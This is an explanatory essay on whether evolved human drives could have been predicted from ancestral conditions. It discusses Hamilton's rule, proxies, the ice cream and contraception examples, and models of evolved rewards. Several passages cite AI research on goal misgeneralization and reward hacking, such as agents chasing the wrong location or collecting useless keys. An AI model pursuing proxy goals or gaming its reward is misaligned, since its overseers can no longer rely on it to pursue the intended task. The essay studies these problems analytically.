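# Could the human drives that evolution produced have been predicted?

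## Genetic fitness, evolved drives and what there was to predict

Natural selection shaped human hunger, sexual desire, attachment to children and concern for status by favouring the variants that helped ancestors pass on the most copies of their genes. Yet hardly anyone makes passing on genes their goal. People eat sweets that harm them, have sex using contraception, and spend years learning an instrument. Someone who had studied those ancestors and their surroundings closely, but had never seen a modern city, might have predicted some of this behaviour and missed the rest. How much they could have predicted is primarily a question for biology and psychology, but some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also study it because they face a version of it with the systems they train.

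### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Relatives count because a gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread through the sister's young if she carries it too. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton named the quantity in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) and based it on the probability that relatives share a gene. If an animal carries a gene, the probability that a relative has inherited a copy of it is one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling and one eighth for a cousin.

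From this comes the condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness (one half for full siblings).

Suppose an animal gives up two young of its own to feed a full sister's brood. Each of its own young would have carried the helping gene with probability one half, so the gene loses one expected copy. Each extra niece or nephew carries the gene with probability one quarter. If the sister raises five more young than she would have managed alone, the gene gains 1.25 expected copies, more than it loses, and it spreads. In the rule's terms, the sisters' relatedness of one half times 5 extra young is 2.5, which is more than the 2 young given up. With only three extra young, the product is 1.5, which is less than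 2, and the gene becomes rarer.

Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, had already illustrated the break-even point by saying that an animal acting on this principle would die to save three brothers but not two. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly made the same point earlier, in a London pub in the 1950s, when he offered his life for eight cousins or two brothers. Birch (2017), in *The philosophy of social evolution part 2*, notes that not everyone believes the story.

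When siblings help each other, crediting an animal with both the young it raises thanks to its siblings and the young its siblings raise thanks to it counts the same offspring twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show that for full siblings this error makes helping appear to spread whenever *B* exceeds *C*, when in fact half of *B* has to exceed *C*. Hamilton's definition avoids the error by subtracting the offspring an animal has because of its particular neighbours' help, then adding only the animal's own effects on its neighbours' offspring, scaled by relatedness. Wild and West were replying to biologists who want to replace Hamilton's measure with one that omits the subtraction.

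Researchers still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) cites positions ranging from "almost never holds" to a claim of complete generality. A point from *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) matters more for forecasting behaviour. The usual way to make the rule fit every case is to estimate *B* and *C* by regression, using data from a population in which the trait has already become more common or rarer. The rule then always matches the outcome, because the outcome was used to estimate *B* and *C*. Someone predicting behaviour in advance has no such data and must guess *B* and *C* from how the animals live, which gives only coarse predictions, such as more help for siblings than for cousins at the same cost.

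### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

Field biologists can sometimes put numbers on Hamilton's rule. Long-tailed tits are small birds that may help at another pair's nest. According to *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, a helper loses 0.0287 "genetic equivalents" through poorer survival. It gains about 0.047 from the extra young that survive in the brood, even though its average relatedness to them is only 0.16. Helping therefore brings a net genetic benefit on average, though the birds don't calculate it.

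The reason selection favoured a behaviour is separate from what motivates an animal to do it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of squirrels, whose ancestors survived the winter and bred because they hoarded nuts. A squirrel hoards because it wants to hoard. It need not know about the evolutionary advantage, and quite possibly does not know that hoarding leads to having food later.

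The classic argument that people are in the same position comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, one of the founding papers of evolutionary psychology. They call humans "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". Their main reason is that an animal can act only on what it can detect, and it cannot detect fitness at the moment of acting, since fitness is a long-run comparison with other designs the animal might have had. They give the example of a six-month-old infant whose body puts 12 rather than 14 per cent of its metabolic activity into immune defence. The difference may affect reproduction at age 42, but the infant has no way to detect that. An animal can detect cues, such as sweetness or a familiar face, that went together with success often enough in the past.

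A cue can also stop working. Tooby and Cosmides describe an apparent safeguard against incest, which dulls sexual interest between people who lived in close contact during their first years. Among foragers, growing up together was a reliable sign of kinship. Israeli kibbutzim then raised unrelated children together in small groups, and Tooby and Cosmides report that these children grew up sexually uninterested in one another. The mechanism had not changed. It was now steering people away from perfectly suitable partners. They draw a general conclusion from cases like this: any cue can point to one outcome in one environment and to the opposite in another, so no decision rule could maximise fitness in all of them. (This is also part of the case for expecting many drives instead of a single wish for descendants.)

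Some of Tooby and Cosmides's colleagues held that people can overcome the problem by planning consciously. Tooby and Cosmides agree that people plan, but argue that this does not help because a planner still needs goals, and those goals depend on the same ancestral cues. They also reject the argument that people must be pursuing fitness because the human population grew from five million to five billion in ten thousand years. Better farming and medicine could account for the whole increase even if most other drives were misfiring.

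Yudkowsky and Grognor argue in *Adaptation Executors* that if taste tracked fitness, people who get too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Some people do eat lettuce because they know it is good for them, but cheeseburgers still taste better to them.

Sweetness here is a proxy, meaning something an agent pursues in place of the outcome that selection or training rewarded, because the two went together at the time. Some human wants may not even be proxies. Besides adaptations, Tooby and Cosmides recognise chance effects and by-products. A by-product did not improve fitness itself but came with a trait that did, so a forecaster who reasons only from what was useful will miss it.

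The definition of a proxy mentions training because the same thing can happen to a machine. Developers repeatedly adjust an AI system towards behaviour that scores well, and the finished system may pursue something that merely accompanied a good score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this its usual name, goal misgeneralization, and defines it as a system keeping its abilities in new conditions but pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that learned to reach a coin that was always in the same place may skilfully go to the wrong place once the coin is moved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case closer to the human one, in which an agent that used keys to open boxes kept collecting keys when most of them no longer opened anything. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the system must still be capable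 of the intended task, so one that simply stops working in new conditions does not qualify. Human drives are of interest here because, if a well-informed observer could have listed the proxies that people ended up with, testers might hope to list a trained system's proxies in advance and check for them. It is disputed whether evolution and training are similar enough for that.

### Drive, trigger and later expression

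Whether human drives could have been predicted is three separate questions, and two people can disagree about the answer simply because they have different ones in mind. The first is about the drive, an evolved motive that makes an animal seek or avoid something for its own sake. For example, would humans like sweet things? The second is about the trigger, the exact set of stimuli that sets off the drive, including stimuli the animal's ancestors never met. Which substances would taste sweet to humans? The third is about later expression, which is what humans do with the drive once they have new options. Would they make ice cream?

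The drive to eat sugar looks easy to predict. Yudkowsky and Grognor treat calories as the scarce resource in the ancestral diet. Sugar supplies calories, and the tongue can detect it directly. Brains already had a reward system, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* reasonably argues that linking one sensation to that system is far simpler than linking a concept like nutrition, which ancestral brains did not have. An observer who knew the diet would have expected a liking for sweetness, but would have been less sure how strong it would be or how soon it would fade with a full stomach.

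What would trigger the sweet taste is harder to predict. Selection could correct a taste receptor's response only to substances that the ancestors actually put in their mouths, which left its response to other molecules unconstrained. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of saccharin, which has the taste that once reliably indicated nourishment but does not nourish. To foresee saccharin, the observer would need to know the receptor's chemistry in detail, and she could not learn that from knowledge of fruit and honey. She could still predict that the receptor would probably also respond to some substances that provide no nourishment.

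Ice cream requires dairy herds, a means of freezing and a great deal of cheap sugar. Nothing in the ancestral record points to it, or to chocolate, which hunter-gatherers did not have, as an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences notes. But one could have made the less specific forecast that if these people ever learned to concentrate what they liked to eat, they would do it, and would keep eating past the point where it did them any good. This is a real forecast because it could have turned out false. It includes foods like ice cream without specifying any of them. Whether that counts as predicting ice cream depends on how much detail a prediction must have, and a good part of the disagreement about human drives is over this question.

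### What the forecaster may know

The forecaster is an imagined observer who knows evolutionary theory and the ancestral environment but has not seen modern life. Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that bore on a given trait, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered to fitness, rather than as a place or period. It therefore differs from trait to trait. The eye and language evolved under different conditions, and the ability of some herding peoples to digest milk as adults is more recent than either. So the forecaster has separate information for each trait about the relevant foods, dangers, diseases and social conditions. She may also study other species, and the body and nervous system that selection had to start from.

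The forecaster may not learn about the past from the drives she is supposed to forecast. Biologists often reason in that direction, and with some reason. As Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, so a well-described adaptation is evidence about the world that shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides infer from male sexual jealousy that female infidelity was a feature of ancestral life. They admit that the method sounds circular, but defend it on the ground that many such inferences have to fit together. That may be good enough for reconstructing the past, but a forecast can't rely on the outcome it is meant to predict. If the only sign that ancestors competed over something is that people now care about it, the forecaster can't assume that they did.

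She also has to make her prediction before she sees the outcome, and make it specific enough to be wrong. Tooby and Cosmides complain that a researcher can always find some story in which a given behaviour increases fitness, if necessary by adding circumstances until it does. Anyone explaining afterwards why a drive was bound to evolve can do the same.

The date of the observer also affects what she has to predict. According to Tooby and Cosmides, nearly all human adaptations were already in place on the eve of farming, some ten thousand years ago. An observer at that time could watch people raid a bees' nest, so she would not need to predict a liking for sweetness. She would still have to predict later developments such as saccharin, the contraceptive pill and the cinema. An observer before the liking for sweetness evolved would have to predict that drive as well, with far less evidence.

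The choice of date matters a lot for art, which is often given as an example of something nobody would have predicted. Art is much older than farming, so a forecaster working just before farming began would already have seen it, and it could surprise only the earlier forecaster. It is fair to use both dates. The earlier forecaster predicts a drive and its trigger before the trait has evolved, with no people to observe. The later one predicts how the drive will be expressed. She knows what people already want and do, and has to say what they will do with those wants once they can make almost anything.

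## The view that human wants could not have been foreseen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the forecaster would have missed much of what people now want. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they are interested in human wants mainly as a precedent for AI. They argue that if nobody could have predicted human wants from the ancestral environment, developers should not expect to predict an AI system's wants from its training. Their case builds on Yudkowsky's explanation, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), of why people have so many separate wants.

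### Why people have many wants instead of one

Yudkowsky argues that a creature could in principle want only to spread its genes. It would not need hunger, because it would eat simply because it knew that animals that don't eat leave no descendants. It would stop eating fatty food if it learned that such food had become bad for it. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. It could also do without curiosity, since it would investigate things of no obvious use if it knew that ancestors who did so had left more descendants.

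On his account, selection did not produce such a creature because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that can't reason this way can't work out that sugary food in autumn becomes the fat that gets it through winter to mate in spring and have young in summer. But if apples taste good, it can learn how to get more of them. So selection built rewards for things close to the animal's own behaviour, such as eating, building nests, scaring off competitors and having sex, even when they led to reproduction only indirectly. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Making them plan for fitness instead would have meant rebuilding the whole motivation system, and selection can't redesign a brain from scratch.

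Our ancestors also didn't know what causes reproductive success. Biologists worked out the full range of causes only in the last century, and Yudkowsky points out that a creature that tried to maximise its fitness without knowing them would have failed badly. Evolution instead gave humans many separate drives, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

This is an explanation after the fact, but the essay does not claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. If anything, the explanation helps a forecaster. She should expect many separate wants, each attached to something an animal can sense, and expect people to keep pursuing them after they stop leading to children. She still can't tell from it exactly what will satisfy each want, which is the subject of the later argument.

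### Squirrels, beavers and taste buds

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how selection arrives at a particular want. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to have descendants would have to understand how winter, food and mating are related. Its ancestors were dying in winter long before any squirrel brain could do that. Meanwhile, mutation kept producing squirrels with slightly different preferences. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to live until spring, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. The urge evolved first and worked well enough to spread, though a squirrel that planned might have done better.

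Squirrels' drive to hide nuts doesn't work especially well. According to the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels lose more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. Beavers' drive to stop leaks is also limited. They plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it. Someone who knew that beavers depend on their dams could have predicted a drive to stop leaks, but would have had a harder time predicting that sound triggers it.

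Human taste is built the same way. Sweetness was correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction, so a liking for sweet things is a proxy for a proxy and can stop promoting reproduction if either correlation breaks.

While conditions stay the same, it is hard to tell whether humans want fitness or its proxies. In an interview with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares compared two theories that an observer of early humans might hold. One is that humans really care about reproducing. The other is that they don't, and will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both imply that early humans will have more children as they get cleverer, so observing this doesn't favor either theory. Soares allows that the observer might have suspected a sweet tooth after seeing people gorge on honeycomb.

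The theories make different predictions only when people get new options. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point to sperm and egg banks, which gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring and which hardly anyone rushed to use. They also ran an online poll asking whether respondents would pay one dollar to have a million children born around the world next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30 per cent accepted. The supplement equates the offer to about 21,700 children by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the better figure is about 43,500, which makes the refusals more striking. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the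 poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the offer.

This argument works well against an observer who only counts children, but less well against the forecaster, who may also study the animals' brains. *Thou Art Godshatter* itself gives her a reason to reject the theory that people want fitness, even before she has observed anyone's behavior.

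### Two aliens and a bowl of ice cream

Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) imagines two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what their descendants will want. According to *IABIED Book Review*, one alien reasons that because selection rewards only reproduction, humans will care only about reproduction, choosing food for its nutritional value and having sex only to produce offspring. The other expects humans to have various drives that merely went along with reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food and a concern for loved ones, and to keep valuing those things for themselves even after they discover what selection had favoured. The second alien is right, since people eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception.

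The aliens do worse when they try to be specific. *And it was surprisingly good*, a blog post about the food example, recounts the argument. From what they know of human taste buds and biology, the aliens could work out that people would crave fat and sugar, and perhaps salt. Their obvious guess would be a food like bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. But shops everywhere sell ice cream and hardly any sell bear fat with honey, even though the bear fat better fits what the aliens know. Honey is about 80 per cent sugar and rendered fat is all fat, whereas ice cream is typically about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. People also want their ice cream frozen, which nothing the aliens know about calories or salt would suggest.

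The claim is that someone who knows what selection favoured can predict the general kind of thing people will want, but not the particular things they will choose when they can make whatever they like. This is much weaker than saying that nothing can be predicted. The second alien predicted something quite important, and both could have predicted a taste for fat, sugar and salt. Soares separates some of these points himself in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), where he distinguishes the claim that people trade fitness off against other things they value, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from more contested claims, including one about how special human niceness is.

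The book's wording about AI sometimes goes further. The economist Robin Hanson collected many of the relevant sentences in a review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), which mainly objects that the book's argument would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. In the sentences he quotes, the book calls the link between what an AI was trained for and what it ends up caring about "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle", and a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". Among the claims he doubts, Hanson also lists that one can predict "nothing at all" from past selection or training, which is a stronger claim than any of the sentences he quotes.

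The ice cream example does not support the claim that human wants were unpredictable in principle. The aliens guess wrong because they lack information, some of which has nothing to do with taste. As *And it was surprisingly good* points out, cattle are easier to domesticate than bears, so people would have ended up with dairy products even if they liked ice cream and bear fat equally. The post's author served the bear fat to some fellow writers, who mostly enjoyed it. An alien who knew about farming and had a complete description of the human tongue would have made a better guess. The example supports the narrower claim that a forecast from nutritional needs alone will be coarse, and that filling in the rest takes a great deal of knowledge about other subjects.

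It is also odd to call a mind's preferences practically impossible to predict and then, in the same sentence, predict that they are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones. *IABIED Book Review* defends this by comparing it to a lottery, where you have no idea which number will come up but can be nearly certain that it won't be yours. This is a fair reply if the outcomes people would be happy with are a tiny share of the possible ones and training does little to favour them. But in the human case selection did favour some outcomes heavily, which let the aliens get as far as predicting fat, sugar and salt. How well the lottery comparison fits AI therefore depends on how much can be predicted, so it can't also be used to show that little can.

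### Kindness as an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness depended on accidents. A wrong guess about kindness would matter more than one about dessert.

One guess about the origin of human kindness starts with ancestral primates, which competed and formed alliances and so benefited from knowing what others were thinking. Brains are complicated and hard to predict, but each primate had a brain much like its neighbours' and could use it as a model by imagining itself in their place. On this account, the imagining was not fully separate from the primate's own feelings, which is why a person may wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. In humans, friendship, romantic love and family love then merged into a general goodwill that can extend to strangers.

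Soares had argued earlier, in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness. Kind ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and were readier to form alliances with them. A record of honesty or easily read intentions would also have earned trust. Even creatures that share each other's aims could differ in how far they share them, how patient they are and what kinds of cheating they notice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Selection might have given them instincts for telling a relative who shares 50 per cent of their ancestry from one who shares 12.5 per cent. They might ally with anyone else only by explicit agreement, and never develop a fellow feeling that could apply to everybody.

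To predict the moral views of modern people, Klurl and Trapaucius would also have had to predict human culture, including that humans would argue about morals and which ideas they would come to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, helped to end most slavery. That belief may have spread partly because it led Christians to send missionaries abroad.

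The primate story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the truth is probably more complicated. But even if kindness did depend on many details of the primate brain, a forecaster who knew those details could still have predicted it. If she noticed that these animals lived among near-copies of themselves and needed to predict them, she might well have guessed that they would use their own brains to do it. She would have been less sure that imagining another's pain would hurt. Soares also describes, and rejects, an argument that concern for others was no accident. On this argument, people without a conscience have not taken over the population because others can often tell who doesn't really care about them, and those people do less well. If so, caring about others in a way they can check may be an advantage in many kinds of society. Soares replies with the alternatives listed above,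 which show that kindness was not the only solution but leave open how likely it was.

Culture is a bigger problem for the forecaster, because she could not predict the history of Christianity from any amount of research on primate brains. But there has been only one human history, so no one can check whether people would still have turned against slavery if it had gone differently. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is little data on this.

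### Ev comes back after 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, imagines someone who already knows all the drives, unlike the aliens, who had to work them out. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces natural selection with a designer called Ev, an intelligent but not omniscient demigod. He prefers this story because he thinks evolution is too different from AI training to teach much about it, and because he expects future AI programmers to be in roughly the same position as a designer choosing drives for a learning brain.

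Ev works in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants each human to have about as much inclusive fitness as possible, given what the other humans are like. She gives them a brain that learns during life, then carefully chooses its drives. She wants them to avoid injury, so she installs pain. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes sweet tastes rewarding, more so when they are hungry. She tests groups of these humans there and adjusts the design until it works. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

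Much of what she finds is what she intended, since people still like sweet things, sex and eating when hungry. Byrnes sorts what surprises her into three types:

- **Fashions and superstitions.** Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky, or about exactly which tattoos they have.
- **People altering their own drives.** Those who dislike the hunger she gave them take Ozempic, which reduces appetite. Others take Adderall to change how their attention works, or hormonal birth control. Ev had some warning of this, because her test population already had a few mind-altering drugs and methods of contraception.
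- **New technology.** She chose the taste drives with the foods of ancient Africa in mind, and people went on to make ice cream and Coca-Cola. She gave them a liking for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and they now explore video games without leaving the house.

Ev would not have been surprised that people don't care about fitness as such, since nobody in her test population had heard of it and they behaved well enough anyway. Byrnes thinks she might be surprised by how much this came to matter once people could remake their surroundings. When the wasps and trees she designed surprised her, it was usually because of an outside change, such as a change in climate, whereas humans changed their conditions themselves and are still doing it.

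Byrnes does find one pattern in the surprises that Ev could use next time. Ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all stimulate human drives harder and more directly than anything that came before. He calls this a drift towards "reward hacking", which means getting the reward without doing what it was for. Whole cultures tend to drift this way over long periods, but many individuals resist. Byrnes, for instance, does not want to take cocaine. He also thinks technology has so far been bad at satisfying social drives artificially, and he worries that AI companions will change that.

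Byrnes considers the objection that Ev should have seen much of this coming, and makes two replies. First, he says some future AI programmers will be just as careless, because some researchers already propose drives for AI systems that he thinks would obviously lead to callous, power-seeking behaviour. Second, he says the surprises look obvious only in hindsight. An AI that can invent technologies and reshape society will have options that never occurred to its designers, so its choices seem hard to predict.

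The point about careless programmers concedes some of the argument, since it implies that a careful one could have done better. Hindsight is the stronger reply, but it applies to Byrnes as well, because he knows how human history turned out and he decides what Ev failed to think of. A more imaginative Ev could have reasoned that creatures who like sweetness and are good at making things will one day make very sweet things, and so arrived at his pattern 100,000 years early. She would still not have foreseen Coca-Cola, and Byrnes mostly says only that she would not have seen such things coming "in any detail".

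Ev knows every drive exactly, so she is mistaken only about how the drives are later expressed. If Byrnes is right about her, even a perfect list of human drives would not have been enough to predict what people do with them. But her mistakes are not evidence about whether someone could have compiled that list.

### What the view has to show

Defenders of this view need to say how precise a forecast has to be. The reasonable standard is enough precision to avoid a harmful mistake. By that standard, ice cream is a weak example, because aliens who had stocked up on bear fat and honey for human guests would have disappointed them only slightly. Contraception is a better example, because anyone counting on humans to have as many children as possible would have been badly wrong. But the second alien had already predicted it in general terms.

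They also need to show that a forecaster who made a serious attempt, using all the information she is allowed, would still be wrong. Thought experiments can't show this, because the author decides how much the aliens know and how hard they think. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work in AI and reject the book's conclusion, complain that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables. The complaint is fair for the claim about human wants. The squirrel and taste bud examples make it plausible that wants diverge from fitness, but they don't measure how well anyone could have predicted the way they diverged.

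The best evidence for this view would be a common and important human want that doesn't come under any drive the forecaster would have listed. Erich Grunewald, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, suggests that poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism and philosophy would have been essentially impossible to predict from first principles. These are harder cases than ice cream because it is much less clear which drive each of them satisfies. If people play chess mostly for status, for example, then the forecaster failed to predict the game but not the reason people play it. It would be a much bigger failure if some of these pursuits satisfy no drive she could have named.

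## The view that the main drives could have been foreseen

Other writers think the forecaster could have named most of the important human drives and would have been right to expect people to keep them. They need not claim that she could have foreseen ice cream or chess. They argue partly that people today still seem to want much the same things as their remote ancestors did. Economists and computer scientists have also built models for working out what a creature should want, given the conditions it lives in, and the forecaster could use the same method.

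### An anthropologist 100,000 years ago

In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose imagines an anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed some fairly universal tendencies, such as empathy, parental instinct and a desire for revenge, but would not have said that these people were trying to have as many babies as possible. She might also have predicted that these tendencies would outlast changes in culture, because inborn reward systems in the brain produce them in every generation. Belrose thinks this prediction would have been right. The reward signals have to be simple enough for the genome to encode, and they are easy to trick, yet they give nearly everyone much the same motives.

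This prediction could have failed. People now live among millions of strangers and have courts to punish offenders, but they still want revenge on those who hurt them. An observer who thought revenge was only a custom of small bands would have expected it to fade.

But the anthropologist can observe people who already have these drives, so she only has to predict that the drives will last. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree with her, since nobody would make ice cream if the old liking for sugar and fat had disappeared. Belrose's argument counters the claim that technology changed human wants beyond recognition, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted empathy or the desire for revenge before they evolved.

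### Selection for particular traits

Some critics of the comparison between evolution and AI training make the related argument that selection favours particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them, though biologists often say that selection favours fitness itself. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all of his palest moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If the gene variant for paleness starts at a frequency of 60 per cent, it reaches 67.5 per cent in the next generation. The breeder could calculate the variant's fitness from these figures, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness rather than paleness. Birds did something similar to England's peppered moths. When factory soot blackened some cities, dark moths became harder to see and grew more common, and when the air got cleaner, pale moths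 took over again.

On this account, selection favoured separate traits in humans, among them a desire for sex, a desire for children and a readiness to look after them, so there was never a single goal to depart from. Most people still have all three traits. Care for children never overrode everything else. In a 1984 study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and generally have fewer children than farmers, whose children soon start work. If parents have always weighed children against other wants, a couple who stop at one child today may be acting on the same drives as their ancestors.

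Unlike a breeder with changing tastes, natural selection consistently favours traits that help organisms survive in their environment. It favoured dark moths on sooty surfaces because they survived better there, and it would presumably have favoured green moths on green surfaces. Without this consistency, knowing the environment wouldn't have helped a forecaster predict which traits would be selected.

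A drive can also stay the same and lead to new behaviour. People who fear death or care about others have to work out what to do about it, whereas an animal that blinks has almost no choice of method. For most of history nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox. Their ancestors would have understood the motive, even if they didn't understand the vaccine. This supports the claim that the drives lasted, but, as in the story of Ev, knowing the drives would not have been enough to predict what people did.

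### Why a creature would want food as well as descendants

Predicting drives requires a way to infer wants from the conditions in which they evolve. Economists have worked on this problem because they were puzzled that people value anything besides descendants, when only descendants count in natural selection. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) address the puzzle with a small model in *Information, evolution and utility*.

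A creature gets one chance to eat. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it goes without, with probability *q*. It would do best to eat whenever *p* is larger than *q*, but it knows neither number. It has a clue about each, such as how close a rival is or how bad the drought looks, and it turns both clues into estimates by the same rule of thumb. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the creature and failing is worth 0. Eating is worth an additional amount *y*, whatever happens afterwards. The creature therefore eats when

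(estimated *p* − estimated *q*) + *y* > 0.

If *y* is zero, the creature eats only as a means to having descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is the best design for a creature that interprets its clues correctly. More exactly, it is best if the two options really are equally good, on average, in the cases where the creature judges them equal. If eating is in fact better in those cases, creatures that like eating for its own sake will leave more descendants. The best *y* is the one that satisfies

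E[*p* − *q* | estimated *p* − estimated *q* = −*y*] = 0,

which means that the creature should be undecided exactly when there is, on average, nothing to choose between the options.

In one of their examples, the creature knows its exact chance of surviving to reproduce if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it goes without food, its chance is always one third, but it doesn't know this. Its only clue is a random number, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so on average it overrates going without. When the two options look equally good to it, eating is better by one sixth on average. The best value of *y*, its liking for food, is one third, which raises its chance of surviving to reproduce from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. Perfect knowledge would raise it to about 55.6 per cent, so the liking makes up for only part of its ignorance.

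An animal with better beliefs wouldn't need built-in likings, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can't easily supply those beliefs. Small mutations can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. Likewise, mutations can easily strengthen sexual desire, but they can hardly produce an animal that knows a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time.

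Under the model, the forecaster should expect desires for things that mattered to reproduction and that her animals could not reason about reliably, such as food and sex. Courtship may not qualify, because an animal that likes sex and has learned what leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. She should expect the strongest urges where an animal is unlikely ever to have a good reason to hold back. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds, and coughing after water goes down the wrong way.

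But the guidance is hard to apply, because the strength of a desire depends on the mistakes the creature makes in close cases rather than on how valuable the thing is. In another example, the creature's estimates of both options are correct on average, yet it still does best with some dislike of one of them. To predict even whether a desire or a dislike would evolve, the forecaster would have to know how the animals misjudged their circumstances when the decision was close.

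With enough such information, the reasoning can reach fine detail. Suppose that game moved around from year to year, so a hunter's recent experience was a good guide to whether a trip was worthwhile, but a poor guide to famine, because a bad year could follow many good ones. Selection would then favour hunters who relied on their own judgement about whether to go hunting, but relied on it less about whether to eat meat that was already there. A strong liking for steak would make a hunter eat the meat in front of him, but would also send him on too many bad hunting trips. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a moderate liking works better if it comes with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. This would explain why people find cashews easy to leave in the pantry and hard to resist on the coffee table. However, Samuelson and Swinkels already knew about this behaviour, and they chose the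 facts about game and famine to fit it.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion by modeling nature as an employer who can choose what an employee wants but can't pass on any information directly. Nature's information covers whatever stayed the same long enough for selection to act on it, such as the fact that fatty food provides energy. The individual knows about local conditions, such as where the prey is today. Under certain assumptions, Rayo and Robson prove that the individual makes the best possible choice if it wants offspring and also places some value on the action itself. That extra value has more influence where nature's information is more precise than the individual's. A forecaster would therefore expect animals to be born wanting what was good for their ancestors everywhere, and to learn the local details for themselves.

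Both models assume a creature that can already pursue having descendants as a goal. Yudkowsky holds that ancestral animals couldn't do this. If he is right, their likings for food and sex had to produce all the behavior that led to descendants, which makes such likings even more predictable.

### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have carried out a similar derivation by brute force. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Programmers usually reward the program for whatever they want done. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the reward as something that evolution might have chosen, and ask which reward would lead a given learner to the highest fitness. They define the best reward, *r*\*, as

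*r*\* = argmax E[*F*(*h*)], taken over all rewards *r* in *R*.

Here *R* is the set of rewards that the learner's makeup allows, *h* is everything that happens in one lifetime, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime. E is the average over many lifetimes, in each of which the learner pursues reward *r* in an environment drawn at random from a given range. The set *R* includes rewards based only on fitness, so the best reward can't do worse than those. It can do better if the learner has too little time to learn or misunderstands its world.

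Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already tried this on a simulated animal that gets hungry and thirsty. It lives on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms with gaps between them. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their positions change between lifetimes but not within one. Eating relieves the animal's hunger for one time step. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness.

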